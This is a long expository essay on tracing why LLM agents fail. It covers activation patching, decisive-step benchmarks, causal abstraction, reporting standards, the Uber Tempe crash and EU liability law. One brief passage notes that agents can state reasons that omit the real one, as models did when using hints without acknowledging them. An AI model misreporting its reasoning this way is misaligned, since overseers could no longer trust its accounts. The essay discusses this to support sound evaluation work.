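Most of this research began with short prompts, while a real agent's context may contain many thousands of tokens. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B usually called a tool when asked to "write" a piece of code but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same code. They kept pairs of prompts in which changing this one verb reversed the decision.

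Copying the layer 24 state at the last position from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt made the model call the tool every time. Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs, which gave them a vector they could add to a state to encourage tool calls or subtract to discourage them.

In customer-service runs with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and up to 43 tools, subtracting the same vector prevented 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it caused a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have written text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The vector clearly affects decisions in long contexts, but the model still made most of the tool calls without it, so a result of 100% on matched prompts doesn't reliably indicate how much one state controls in a real run.

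Instructions on how to format a tool call had already made a call very likely, and verbs such as "discuss" made one less likely. The verb may therefore explain why the agent called a tool rather than answering in text, but not why a call was already so likely.

An agent's answers about its situation can depend on different internal states than its actions do. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small Qwen models the task of moving files without touching locked ones. They created pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked at the start, and copied internal states from one to the other. They measured the effect of a patch as the share of the total difference it recovered, as in the refund example.

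When the models acted without reasoning first, states in the earlier history recovered up to 57% of the difference in the action for one model and 39% for the other. When Mouseli and Moayedi instead asked whether the file was locked, states at the question's words mattered most. In another set of histories, an event switched the lock after the start. When the models still relied on the old value, the earlier history recovered 81% and 86% of the difference in the action. Similarly, asking the refund agent which policy it thinks is current could test a different computation from the one that led to the payment.

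Information that researchers can read from an agent's states doesn't always give them control over what it does:

- Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained a probe to detect which earlier tool results supplied the inputs to later calls. It ranked a real link above a false one about 87% of the time, compared with 79% for a probe that knew only the order of the calls. Patching these states changed what a probe read later in the run but not the tool call that the agent made.
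- Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an agent finding its way through a grid. They could partly predict from its states how settled its decision was. But replacing a selected part of those states with the part from another decision never produced the intended action, and replacing the full states at the last 12 reasoning tokens did so in only 20.8% of cases.

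Editing the written reasoning worked much better in the grid experiment. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure of another action. The hidden states still mattered, since the added sentence also has to act through them, but the sentence probably changed many of them together in a way that the patches did not.

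The relevant layers may also shift during a run. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) found that, in a coding task with several turns, later turns depended on more layers, and deeper ones, than earlier turns. A location found in step 1 of the refund run might therefore be the wrong one to examine in step 4.

When agents asked unnecessary questions, Zavattari and colleagues could read from the model's internal states, in four of the five families, that it had correctly recognized the request as clear. Changing that information did not affect whether the model asked. Internal tracing thus corrected the obvious diagnosis that these agents had misunderstood the request. Training them to recognize clear requests would have targeted an ability they already had.

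Zavattari and colleagues originally planned to study a different failure, in which agents repeated a question the user had already answered. Three models did this 45% to 67% of the time. The problem disappeared when the harness included the agent's previous question in its context, so the researchers did not need to search the model's layers for the cause.

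## Limits of explaining an outcome by one step

In the refund run, the payment at step 5 put the correct outcome out of reach. Many failed runs contain no step like that.

### How often a decisive step exists

Naagarajan and Streif measured how often such a step exists in SILENT-Bench, their collection of runs that can fail without an error message. In each run, a simulated customer asks an agent to change an airline booking or a retail order, and success depends on the final state of the database. The agent, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, failed in 596 of 660 runs. For each failure, the researchers used the database check described earlier to test, after every step, whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. They counted a step as decisive if this was possible before the step but not after it.

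The answer changed in 66 of the 596 failures, or 11.1%. In the other 530, the correct actions would still have worked at the end. Naagarajan and Streif call these failures omissions, because the agent gave up without doing anything that ruled out success.

The figure of 11.1% is not a general rate. The share varied widely between tasks and agents:

| Tasks | Agent | Failures | Share with a verified decisive step |
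|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 154 | 36.4% |
| Retail orders | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 442 | 2.3% |
| Retail orders, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| Telecom support, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| Software repair | CoderForge, 32 billion parameters | 198 | 7.6% |

Before using the check in a new environment, Naagarajan and Streif compared its results with the benchmark's own scoring on complete runs. The results matched in 116 of 120 retail runs and all 100 telecom runs on the newer benchmark. They matched in only 80 of 100 airline runs on that benchmark, so the researchers left the airline tasks out.

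Whether a failure has a decisive step depends on the agent as well as the task. In a smaller set of airline failures, 12 of the 34 from the Llama model (35.3%) had a verified decisive step, compared with none of the 30 from a Mistral model. A failure can have such a step if the agent took wrong actions, but not if it gave up.

The result also depends heavily on how one defines the point at which success becomes impossible. For software repair, Naagarajan and Streif applied the reference fix to the agent's code at each point and ran the tests. By this standard, success became impossible in 7.6% of failures. When they checked only whether the reference fix still applied as a patch, the share rose to 52.4%. An agent can presumably rewrite the lines that a patch must match without making the bug harder to fix.

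The database check has a similar weakness because it tries only one list of correct actions. If the shop could charge the customer 160 euros to reverse the overpayment, the right balance would still be reachable after step 5. The check would report that balance as unreachable unless the charge was on the list.

A failure without an irreversible step can still have a good place to intervene. Suppose the refund agent passes the customer to a human at step 5, but would have paid the right amount half the time if it had chosen again. Shen and colleagues' method would find a large loss at that step, although the database check finds nothing. In ReplayRCA, 57 of the 62 failures had a single-action repair that worked at least once. The 11.1% therefore measures how often an agent made success impossible, which is a much stricter condition than making failure more likely.

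### When experts name different steps

Many runs contain several mistakes. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 hand-annotated agent traces, Naagarajan and Streif count more than one marked error in 81.1% of the traces, with an average of about four.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 logs of 121 teams of agents, to study such cases. Three experts each reviewed all the logs alone and decided for every step whether it had led to the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

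The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. Disagreement between some pairs of experts reached about 60%. One reason is that a task can have several sensible approaches. If one expert expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts them starting by writing code, the two experts will blame different steps.

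In and colleagues conclude that a diagnosis should list several steps, ranked by how many experts marked each one. They score a language model's list against the experts' list with a standard measure of ranking quality:

score = Σ gᵣ / log₂(r + 1), divided by the highest possible total

where gᵣ is the share of experts who marked the step that the model put in place r. Suppose all three experts mark step 4 of the refund run, two mark step 3 and one marks step 5. A model that ranks them 3, 4, 5 gets the top step wrong but still scores 0.92.

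With five places counted, the best model scored 0.58 on teams that people designed, versus 0.24 for random guessing. On teams that a program assembled, the best score was 0.81, versus 0.42 for random guessing. In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made models look bad at this task by accepting only one answer. They are partly right, but the new score also gives credit for near misses, so it can't show that models have become good at finding the most important step.

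The disagreement has two possible sources, which MP-Bench doesn't separate. In and colleagues gave the experts no guidance on how to interpret a failure, to avoid biasing them. One expert may have looked for the origin of the error and another for the last chance to prevent it. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who shared a definition, agreed moderately well on the step, although the two studies measured agreement differently.

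Listing several steps still helps an evaluator who hasn't run any replays, because it keeps candidates that one reader would have missed. On the teams that people had designed, asking three different models once each gave better lists than asking the best single model three times. But agreement among readers doesn't establish that a step caused the outcome. Replays can show that a step marked by all three had no effect, or that one marked by a single expert had a large effect.

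### Causes that stay the same in every replay

Some causes don't appear in any list of steps. Suppose the refund agent's training made it unusually eager to please customers. After opening the old policy, it overpays in 60% of runs, while another model with the same instructions, ticket and policy overpays in 10%. The eagerness explains much of the shop's losses, but every replay uses the same trained model. If θ stands for the model's weights, a replay experiment measures

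effect of a step = P(overpayment | step changed, θ) − P(overpayment | step kept, θ)

The weights are the same on both sides. The experiment can show that the old policy raised the chance of overpayment from about 0 to 0.60, but not why it rose to 0.60 rather than 0.10. For that, the evaluator has to keep the history the same and change the model:

effect of the model = P(overpayment | same history, θ) − P(overpayment | same history, θ′)

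With the figures above, this effect is 0.50. Shah's software allows such a swap from any step onwards. However, two models from different companies differ in many ways, so the swap shows that something about the model mattered, but not what. A developer can make a more precise comparison by using versions of the same model from before and after one stage of training, but the shop usually can't do this.

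Other causes are missing from the trace because they are things that never happened. For example, nobody at the shop had to approve the 200-euro payment. No run required approval, so comparing traces would not reveal this cause. An evaluator can still test it by adding an approval rule to the replay, but first has to think of the rule.

A search can also miss pressure that builds up gradually. Suppose a customer sends twenty messages, each slightly more insistent than the last, and each raises the chance of overpayment by 2 percentage points, from 10% at the start to 50% at the end. By the formula used earlier for single steps, the evaluator would need about 9,800 continuations with a message and as many without it to detect the effect of removing that one message. Detecting the effect of removing all twenty would take only about 20 on each side. With a few hundred replays per step, whichever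 message happened to show the largest drop would look decisive, and a second set of replays would probably pick a different one.

The evaluator should therefore test groups of steps when single steps show little effect, for example by replacing all twenty messages with calm versions. Group tests also help when either of two causes is enough to produce the outcome, or when another part of the system compensates for the one the evaluator removed. However, they are less precise. If the calm messages prevent the overpayment, the evaluator should attribute it to the customer's persistence rather than to any single message.

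### Too specific and too general

An explanation can name the right step but describe it at the wrong level of detail. In a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Saying she pecked because the target was scarlet is too specific, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Saying she pecked because it had a color is too general, since she would have ignored a blue target. Saying she pecked because it was red avoids both faults, which meets the requirement Yablo called proportionality.

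James Woodward, in *Proportionality* (2021), proposes a version that treats the two faults differently. "Because it had a color" is false, since it implies that Sophie would peck at any colored target. "Because it was scarlet" omits the fact that she would also peck at other reds. For Woodward, such an omission makes a causal claim worse but not false, so proportionality is a matter of degree.

This avoids an objection to stricter versions. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, the claim "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is more detailed than necessary, but calling it false would be odd.

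An evaluator can look for the right level of detail by editing the policy that the agent opens at step 3. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Policy that the agent opens | Chance of paying 200 euros |
|---|---|
| Old policy, unchanged | 0.60 |
| Old policy with today's date | 0.60 |
| Old policy with 20 percent instead of 100 | about 0 |
| Current policy with 100 percent instead of 20 | 0.60 |

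These results suggest that the agent paid 200 euros because the policy it opened specified 100 percent. This is a better explanation than the natural one, that the policy was outdated, because the policy's age made no difference to the agent and an old policy with the right percentage would have done no harm. Saying that the agent paid because it opened a policy would be too general.

The right level also depends on how the evaluator describes the outcome. If the question is why the agent paid more than 40 euros, "100 percent" is too specific, because 60 percent would also have led it to pay more than 40 euros. "More than 20 percent" is the better answer.

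### Why a longer list of causes is not better

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objected to Woodward that if leaving out true information is a fault, the best explanation might seem to be one that covers every possible cause. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her or offers her food. "She pecked because she saw red, was tickled or was offered food" covers more cases than "she pecked because she saw red", but it is clearly a worse explanation of this particular peck.

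Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the middle level by arguing that explanations should identify changes that would have altered the outcome. From "She saw red," we can learn that changing the color alone would have prevented the peck. We can't learn this from the longer explanation, because it leaves open that somebody tickled her. It also suggests useless changes, such as keeping feathers away from her.

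The same reasoning explains why an explanation improves when it covers more shades of red but not when it adds tickling. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, so these are alternative values of its color, and "red" summarizes them without losing anything useful. Tickling can happen whatever the target's color, so combining it with redness in one explanation hides which of them caused the outcome.

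In the refund case, 100 percent and 20 percent are alternative values of one line in the policy, so a good explanation should cover both. A leftover promise in the agent's instructions and a note in its memory are separate from the policy and could exist alongside it. If neither was present in this run, it would still be true to say "The agent overpaid because of an old policy, a leftover promise or a saved note", but that explanation would send somebody to look for a note that had nothing to do with the payment.

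Blanchard accepts a longer list of causes as an answer to a general question, such as why pigeons peck. Similarly, a shop that wants to know all the ways its agents could overpay would need all three causes, but an investigator explaining one payment needs the one that caused it.

Proportionality also gives a reason not to explain the refund by listing the model's internal numbers. Many slightly different sets of activations would have led to the same payment, so a complete list is too specific, as "scarlet" is when any red would have had the same effect. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, also denies that listing a network's weights and architecture would explain its output, and proposes judging understanding by how successfully people can use the system. Researchers routinely read and change the weights and activations of open models, so Páez's argument is wrong about those models where it relies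 on nobody being able to access the hidden layers to check such a list. Even so, a list of billions of numbers that can be checked is still not an explanation that anyone can use.

Readable steps are not always detailed enough to explain an outcome. If the agent wrote "a full refund is due" each time but paid 200 euros in some circumstances and 40 euros in others, the sentence would leave out something that affected the payment. The evaluator would then need a more detailed account, perhaps from elsewhere in the context or inside the model.

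### Judging a decision without the full mechanism

Many people who ask for an explanation want to know whether a decision was justified. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that a short explanation in terms of something like beliefs and goals is often enough for this, provided that it reliably predicts the system's behavior. For example, a city council that bans tall buildings explains that it wants to protect local parks and believes the ban will do so. Residents can judge the decision on that basis without scans of the members' brains.

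The same can work for a machine. In one well-known case, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. The explanation "It treats snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out almost all of the network's calculation, but it is enough to show that the classifier relied on a bad cue and is likely to label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

The equivalent explanation for the refund would be that the agent took the old policy to be in force and tried to follow it. From this, the shop can judge that the payment was a mistake and predict that the agent will tend to refund 100 percent for a damaged chair if it opens the same policy again.

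Zerilli accepts that some purposes need more detail. An engineer repairing a malfunction may need to know how the parts work. A short explanation can also fail when the system relies on a correlation that nobody understands. If a medical model predicts that asthma patients will recover better from pneumonia, a doctor needs to know that hospitals treat these patients more aggressively before deciding what to do with the prediction.

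The argument is less secure for today's agents than for the systems Zerilli had in mind, such as programs that estimate the risk of reoffending. Zerilli assumes that those systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. An agent that writes its own reasons may leave out the real one, as models did when they used hints without acknowledging them. So an agent's statement that it was following the policy isn't enough to show that it was. Replays with different policies can test whether the statement predicts the agent's behavior.

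### Testing a step-level account against the model

An explanation can predict an agent's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how the agent's network produces them. To test an explanation with causal abstraction, a researcher writes it down as a simple model, makes matching changes in that model and the network, and checks whether the effects match.

Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. The test goes like this:

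1. Give the simple model 1, 3 and 5. It calculates 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Give it 4, 5 and 6. It calculates 4 + 5 = 9, then 9 + 6 = 15.
3. Go back to the first calculation and replace the intermediate sum, 4, with the 9 from the second. The simple model now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on both sets of numbers. Copy the state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the second pass into the first.
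5. Check whether the network also gives 14.

An interchange intervention is activation patching in which a simple model of the network predicts the output after each swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted output. If every part of the simple model has a counterpart in the network and every prediction is correct, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still fail some of these tests, which would mean it reaches its answers differently from the simple model.

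For the refund agent, the step-level account might be that the model takes a percentage from the policy and later multiplies it by the price. A rival account is that the model works out the amount in euros as soon as it reads the policy and uses only that amount in later steps. Both accounts predict a refund of 200 euros for the 200-euro lamp under the old policy.

To tell whether the state holds a percentage or an amount, the evaluator can use a second case, in which a chair cost 150 euros and the current policy refunds 20 percent. The right refund is 30 euros. The evaluator copies the state from the chair case into the lamp case. The model should then refund 40 euros (20 percent of the lamp's 200-euro price) if the state holds a percentage, or 30 euros if it holds an amount.

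The choice of cases matters. Had the chair also cost 200 euros, both accounts would have predicted 40, and both would have passed.

### Different accounts that pass the same tests

Better test cases can't always distinguish between rival accounts, because the researcher also chooses which part of the network corresponds to each part of the simple model. If the researcher has enough freedom in that choice, contradictory accounts can pass every test.

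A network could add three numbers by holding copies of them in one layer and adding all three at once in the next. It would never calculate the sum of any pair, but one researcher might think that it adds the first two numbers first, and another might think that it adds the last two first.

The first researcher describes the layer by the sum of its first two numbers, by its second number and by its third number. These three quantities contain the same information as the original three numbers. The researcher changes the sum to 9, as in the test above, and keeps the second and third numbers at 3 and 5, so the first number has to become 6. The network adds 6 + 3 + 5 and gives 14, as predicted.

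The second researcher describes the same layer using the first number, the sum of the second and third, and the third number. In the second calculation, that sum is 5 + 6 = 11, so the researcher predicts an output of 1 + 11 = 12 after the swap. Changing the sum to 11 while keeping the first and third numbers changes the second number to 6. The network then outputs 1 + 6 + 5 = 12, again as predicted.

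Both predictions would be right for any numbers, so each account has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though both accounts are wrong and they differ on which pair the network adds first.

Results from 2025 show that the problem also occurs in actual neural networks. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through possible explanations of very small networks and found that several algorithms could match the same network. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the rules for matching them are flexible enough. They also obtained perfect scores with randomly initialized language models that could not do the task, so such a score reflects the matching rules more than the model.

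A researcher can limit the problem by allowing only simple matches, choosing them before the test, and checking them on new inputs. In the refund case, this would mean choosing the layer and position first, then testing them on products and percentages not used to choose them. The problem is smaller for explanations in terms of an agent's actions, because the harness already records each tool call as a separate event. The evaluator has much less freedom in deciding what counts as the payment than in deciding which combination of numbers counts as the percentage.

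Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. They draw a comparison with biology, where researchers study molecules, cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the only real one. The best level depends on whether the goal is to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

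This is a good argument for accepting explanations at several levels. One account of the refund can describe steps and another can describe attention heads, and both can be true, just as a heart can pump blood while its cells contract. But the argument doesn't justify accepting both accounts of the addition network, because they contradict each other about the order of the same calculation.

### Whether one repaired run predicts the next

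The best argument for studying the mechanism further is that a successful repair shows what would have happened in only one case. If the agent had opened the current policy, it would have paid 40 euros for this lamp. The shop also wants to know what the agent will do with a chair, a different customer or next year's policy.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, argues that a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a more general rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "A slower ball would not have broken it" helps because we infer that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. "The window would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" may also be true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first. But unless we know the physics, we learn very little from it about why the window broke.

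Machine learning systems can produce counterfactuals of the second kind. One image classifier labeled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana but labeled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Someone who sees only that this one change corrects the label might draw several different conclusions about what the classifier does with yellow objects.

People also seem to learn little from isolated cases. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better than those who received no explanation at identifying the deciding factor or predicting the system's behavior. Participants who received a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting behavior, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision.

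An evaluator can often find a more general rule without looking inside the model. For example, the three edited policies support the rule that the agent follows the percentage in whatever policy it opens and ignores the date. From this rule, the evaluator can predict that the agent would probably follow a forged policy too, even though that hasn't happened.

Supporters of a full mechanistic explanation can reply that the rule may fail in untested circumstances. Perhaps the model does compare dates when two policies are open at once, or ignores percentages when a refund exceeds 1,000 euros. Knowing how it uses the percentage and the date could reveal such exceptions before they affect a customer. Williams and colleagues count showing how a system could be changed or controlled among the main strengths of mechanistic explanations. But current methods only partly explain most computations, and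 a partial explanation may miss the exception too.

The account of this run is enough for the shop to correct the customer's refund and remove the old file. Before letting the agent handle claims worth thousands of euros, the shop needs evidence about many other cases. If the agent made no mistakes in 59 new cases chosen at random from the claims it will handle, the shop could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on such claims was below 5%. Those tests would reveal little about unusual claims, where an account of the mechanism could add the most.

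## Reporting the finding so that others can check and use it

Someone who reads "step 3 caused the overpayment" can't tell whether the evaluator replayed the run hundreds of times or only read the log. A sound report would give the following, in this order:

1. The question, with its contrast: why 200 euros rather than 40?
2. The definition of "decisive", including the smallest effect that counts.
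3. What the record contains and what is missing from it.
4. How closely restored runs matched a reference run, as a measured rate.
5. Which steps the evaluator tested, and which not.
6. The effect of each change compared with a placebo replay, with an interval.
7. Rival steps that another definition might pick.
8. What the finding does not show.

The evaluator should write down the first two items on this list before running any replays and disclose any later changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, whose proposed reporting standard covers much of the list, would also accept a diagnosis without replays of the run in question if the method behind it had already proved accurate on a representative set of cases checked by intervention.

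### A specimen for the refund

With invented figures, a short report might look like this:

> This report examines why the agent refunded 200 euros for a damaged lamp on 3 November when the current policy allowed 40. "Decisive step" here means the earliest mistake whose correction lowers the chance of overpayment by at least 20 percentage points. The shop's log contains every prompt, response and tool result, but not the provider's random seed, and nobody outside the shop has checked it. With the old policy opened at step 3, as in the original run, the agent overpaid in 122 of 200 continuations from the restored state, and in 118 of 200 when the evaluator rebuilt the state by repeating the recorded actions. The difference is 2 points (95% interval −8 to 11), within the margin of 15 set beforehand. With the current policy opened instead, the agent overpaid in 1 of 50 continuations, a drop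 of 59 points (48 to 66). Correcting the conclusion at step 4 lowered the rate by 96 points (84 to 98), but step 4 came later. Rereading the ticket at step 1 lowered it by 2 points (−16 to 20), so a modest effect remains possible. The evaluator did not test step 2, where the log shows no mistake, or steps 5 and 6. Step 3 is the decisive step under this definition. The replays do not show why the old policy was still in the folder, who should have removed it, or how often the agent overpays on other claims.

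A reader who prefers the step with the largest effect can use the same figures to choose step 4 over step 3.

### How much the evidence allows

HANSARD, the proposed recording system described earlier, would attach a grade to every finding. Sardianos and colleagues define four:

| Grade | Evidence | What an investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the trace | A hypothesis |
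| E1 | A sealed record, with proof that nobody altered it or removed entries | What happened on the recorded channels, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | The same, plus replays with a stated interval and search limit | That something caused the outcome |
| E3 | The same, plus independent records from other organizations | Which person or organization was behind it |

The highest grade a finding can reach depends on preparations made before the incident. Without a sealed record, every finding stays at E0, however much work the investigator does afterwards. E3 also requires a standing arrangement with other organizations, such as the shop's payment company, to keep records that can confirm the shop's.

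By this standard the specimen is only a hypothesis, because its log is ordinary. I think that is too strict for a shop that wants to fix its agent. The replays are good evidence of how the agent behaves when it reads those documents, even if somebody tampered with the log, but they can't establish that the agent read them on 3 November. The grade makes more sense in a dispute, where the shop may have a motive to alter the log.

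Even E3 does not establish who is responsible. Hu and colleagues would make a party's share of responsibility proportional to its causal contribution, but set it to zero if the party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. They would judge foreseeability by what a reasonably informed person in the same role would have expected, so a party can't escape responsibility by keeping poor records. They would assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't.

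### When to report no decisive step

Sardianos and colleagues would withhold the causal claim if the provider may have changed the model since the incident without saying so, because the published interval would be meaningless. The evaluator can still describe the run and list the suspected steps.

If the replays work but no step reaches the chosen threshold, the report should state how far the search went. HANSARD searches for causes while holding up to a set number of other events at their recorded values. If it finds none, the result is "no cause found" within that limit, which does not clear anyone of responsibility.

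Sometimes the replays show that the cause is a combination. Sardianos and colleagues worry about what they call attribution laundering, in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Their measure of this is

synergy = [v(all) − Σ v(each)] / v(all)

where v is how much the chance of harm falls when the investigator removes all the agents, or each one alone. Suppose the shop has three refund agents, and if one is missing, another makes the same wrong payment. Removing any one lowers the chance of overpayment by 0.02, and removing all three lowers it by 0.95. The synergy is (0.95 − 0.06)/0.95, or about 0.94, so the report should attribute the overpayment to the group. For the earlier pair of agents, one proposing the payment and one approving it, the synergy is (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

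Nobody has yet calibrated this measure. A company that runs spare agents for reliability would also get a high value, so the number is not evidence of bad intent.

It helps to decide in advance what would make a result unusable. Before looking at any outcomes in ActBench, Pakhomov and Nijkamp decided to rank the routes by which harmful text reached agents only if at least three categories remained after merging. Only two did, so they reported no ranking. The adjusted odds ratio between the two was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the effect could go in either direction.

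### How investigators chose a cause in Tempe

Accident investigators have long had to pick one cause out of many. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

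| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, classifies her as an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
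| 1.2 | It recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The human operator takes the wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The operator, whose job was to intervene, was looking down towards her phone from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact.

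The definitions of a decisive step pick out different moments here too. The earliest error came more than 5 seconds before impact. The point of no return depends on whether it is set by the system's braking limits or the car's. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its own limits, but the car could brake harder, at about 9 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives a stopping distance of 19.3²/(2 × 9), or about 21 meters, and the pedestrian was about 22 meters away. Immediate full braking might just have been enough, ignoring the time brakes take to respond.

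The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A change to the software would probably have helped too. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber had an interest in the answer, but its claim makes it hard to call the operator the only cause. The NTSB likely named her partly because people expected an experimental system to fail sometimes, and she was the main safeguard when it did.

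Alongside the probable cause, the NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their growing complacency, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It ruled out fatigue, inexperience and mechanical faults.

These other factors matter for prevention. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety agency, Arizona and an association of vehicle administrators, although its probable cause concerned one operator. That cause was also broader than a single moment, because the operator had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Correcting only her final glance would have left the habit in place.

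The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Most investigators of AI systems have no such separation between finding causes and assigning liability, so their reports should state plainly that calling a step decisive does not mean anyone is liable for it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act and its new Product Liability Directive both create a need for evidence about what an AI system did:

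| Rule | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of decisions | 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

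The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates for logs. It also postponed the rules that define "high-risk" systems, but not Articles 73 and 86, which concern those systems. It exempts most high-risk systems put on the market before the later dates, unless their design changes significantly. The two articles may therefore have little effect until December 2027.

The refund agent is not high-risk because customer refunds are not among the listed uses, but a bank's agent that assesses loan applications would be high-risk. Such an agent might recommend refusing a loan after opening an outdated lending policy.

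Such a system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* sets out. The article lists required fields only for some biometric systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of the model, partly to find inputs that cause unwanted behavior. Under Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the system. These rules don't explicitly require full prompts, sampling settings or snapshots, so the bank could probably satisfy them with a log that nobody could replay.

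The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link as enough. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

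A provider therefore shouldn't wait until it has found the decisive step to report. It can file an incomplete report first and add the replays later, as part of the investigation that the article also requires. It must tell the authorities before doing any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Deleting the outdated policy to see whether the problem stops could break this rule, so the provider should experiment on a copy.

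Regulators may be able to check the result. When one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office can in many cases order that company to keep data, give access to the system and explain it.

### Proving a defect in court

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as the overpaid refund or the refused loan. It could apply if an agent managing a home's heating switched it off in winter and the pipes burst.

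The homeowner would normally have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require that evidence in an understandable form, so a raw trace of 100,000 tokens would not be enough. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the homeowner may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

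The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, and replays could help. If the pipes also burst in simulations where the heating stays on, the shutdown probably made no difference. But finding the decisive step doesn't prove that the product was defective, because that depends on how safe people are entitled to expect it to be. The decisive step could, for example, be a reasonable response to a false sensor reading.

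Hu and colleagues also discuss a presumption of fault in the separate, proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, as Sardianos and colleagues note, so claimants can't rely on that presumption.

### Whether an explanation gives people what they need

The European Commission's *Article 86* may give the loan applicant a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Replays could support the statement "The system recommended refusal because it applied an expired debt limit, and it would have recommended approval under the current one." This is useful to someone who wants to appeal, but it leaves out whether a bank employee reviewed the recommendation, which is part of the system's role. It may also omit some main elements, because a contrast between two policies leaves out everything that stayed the same, including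 the applicant's income.

The consumer organization BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that explanations of automated decisions can do what people want from them. People want to check that a decision was fair, know what they could change, and detect wider social harm. To do this, they often need to know both which factor mattered and why.

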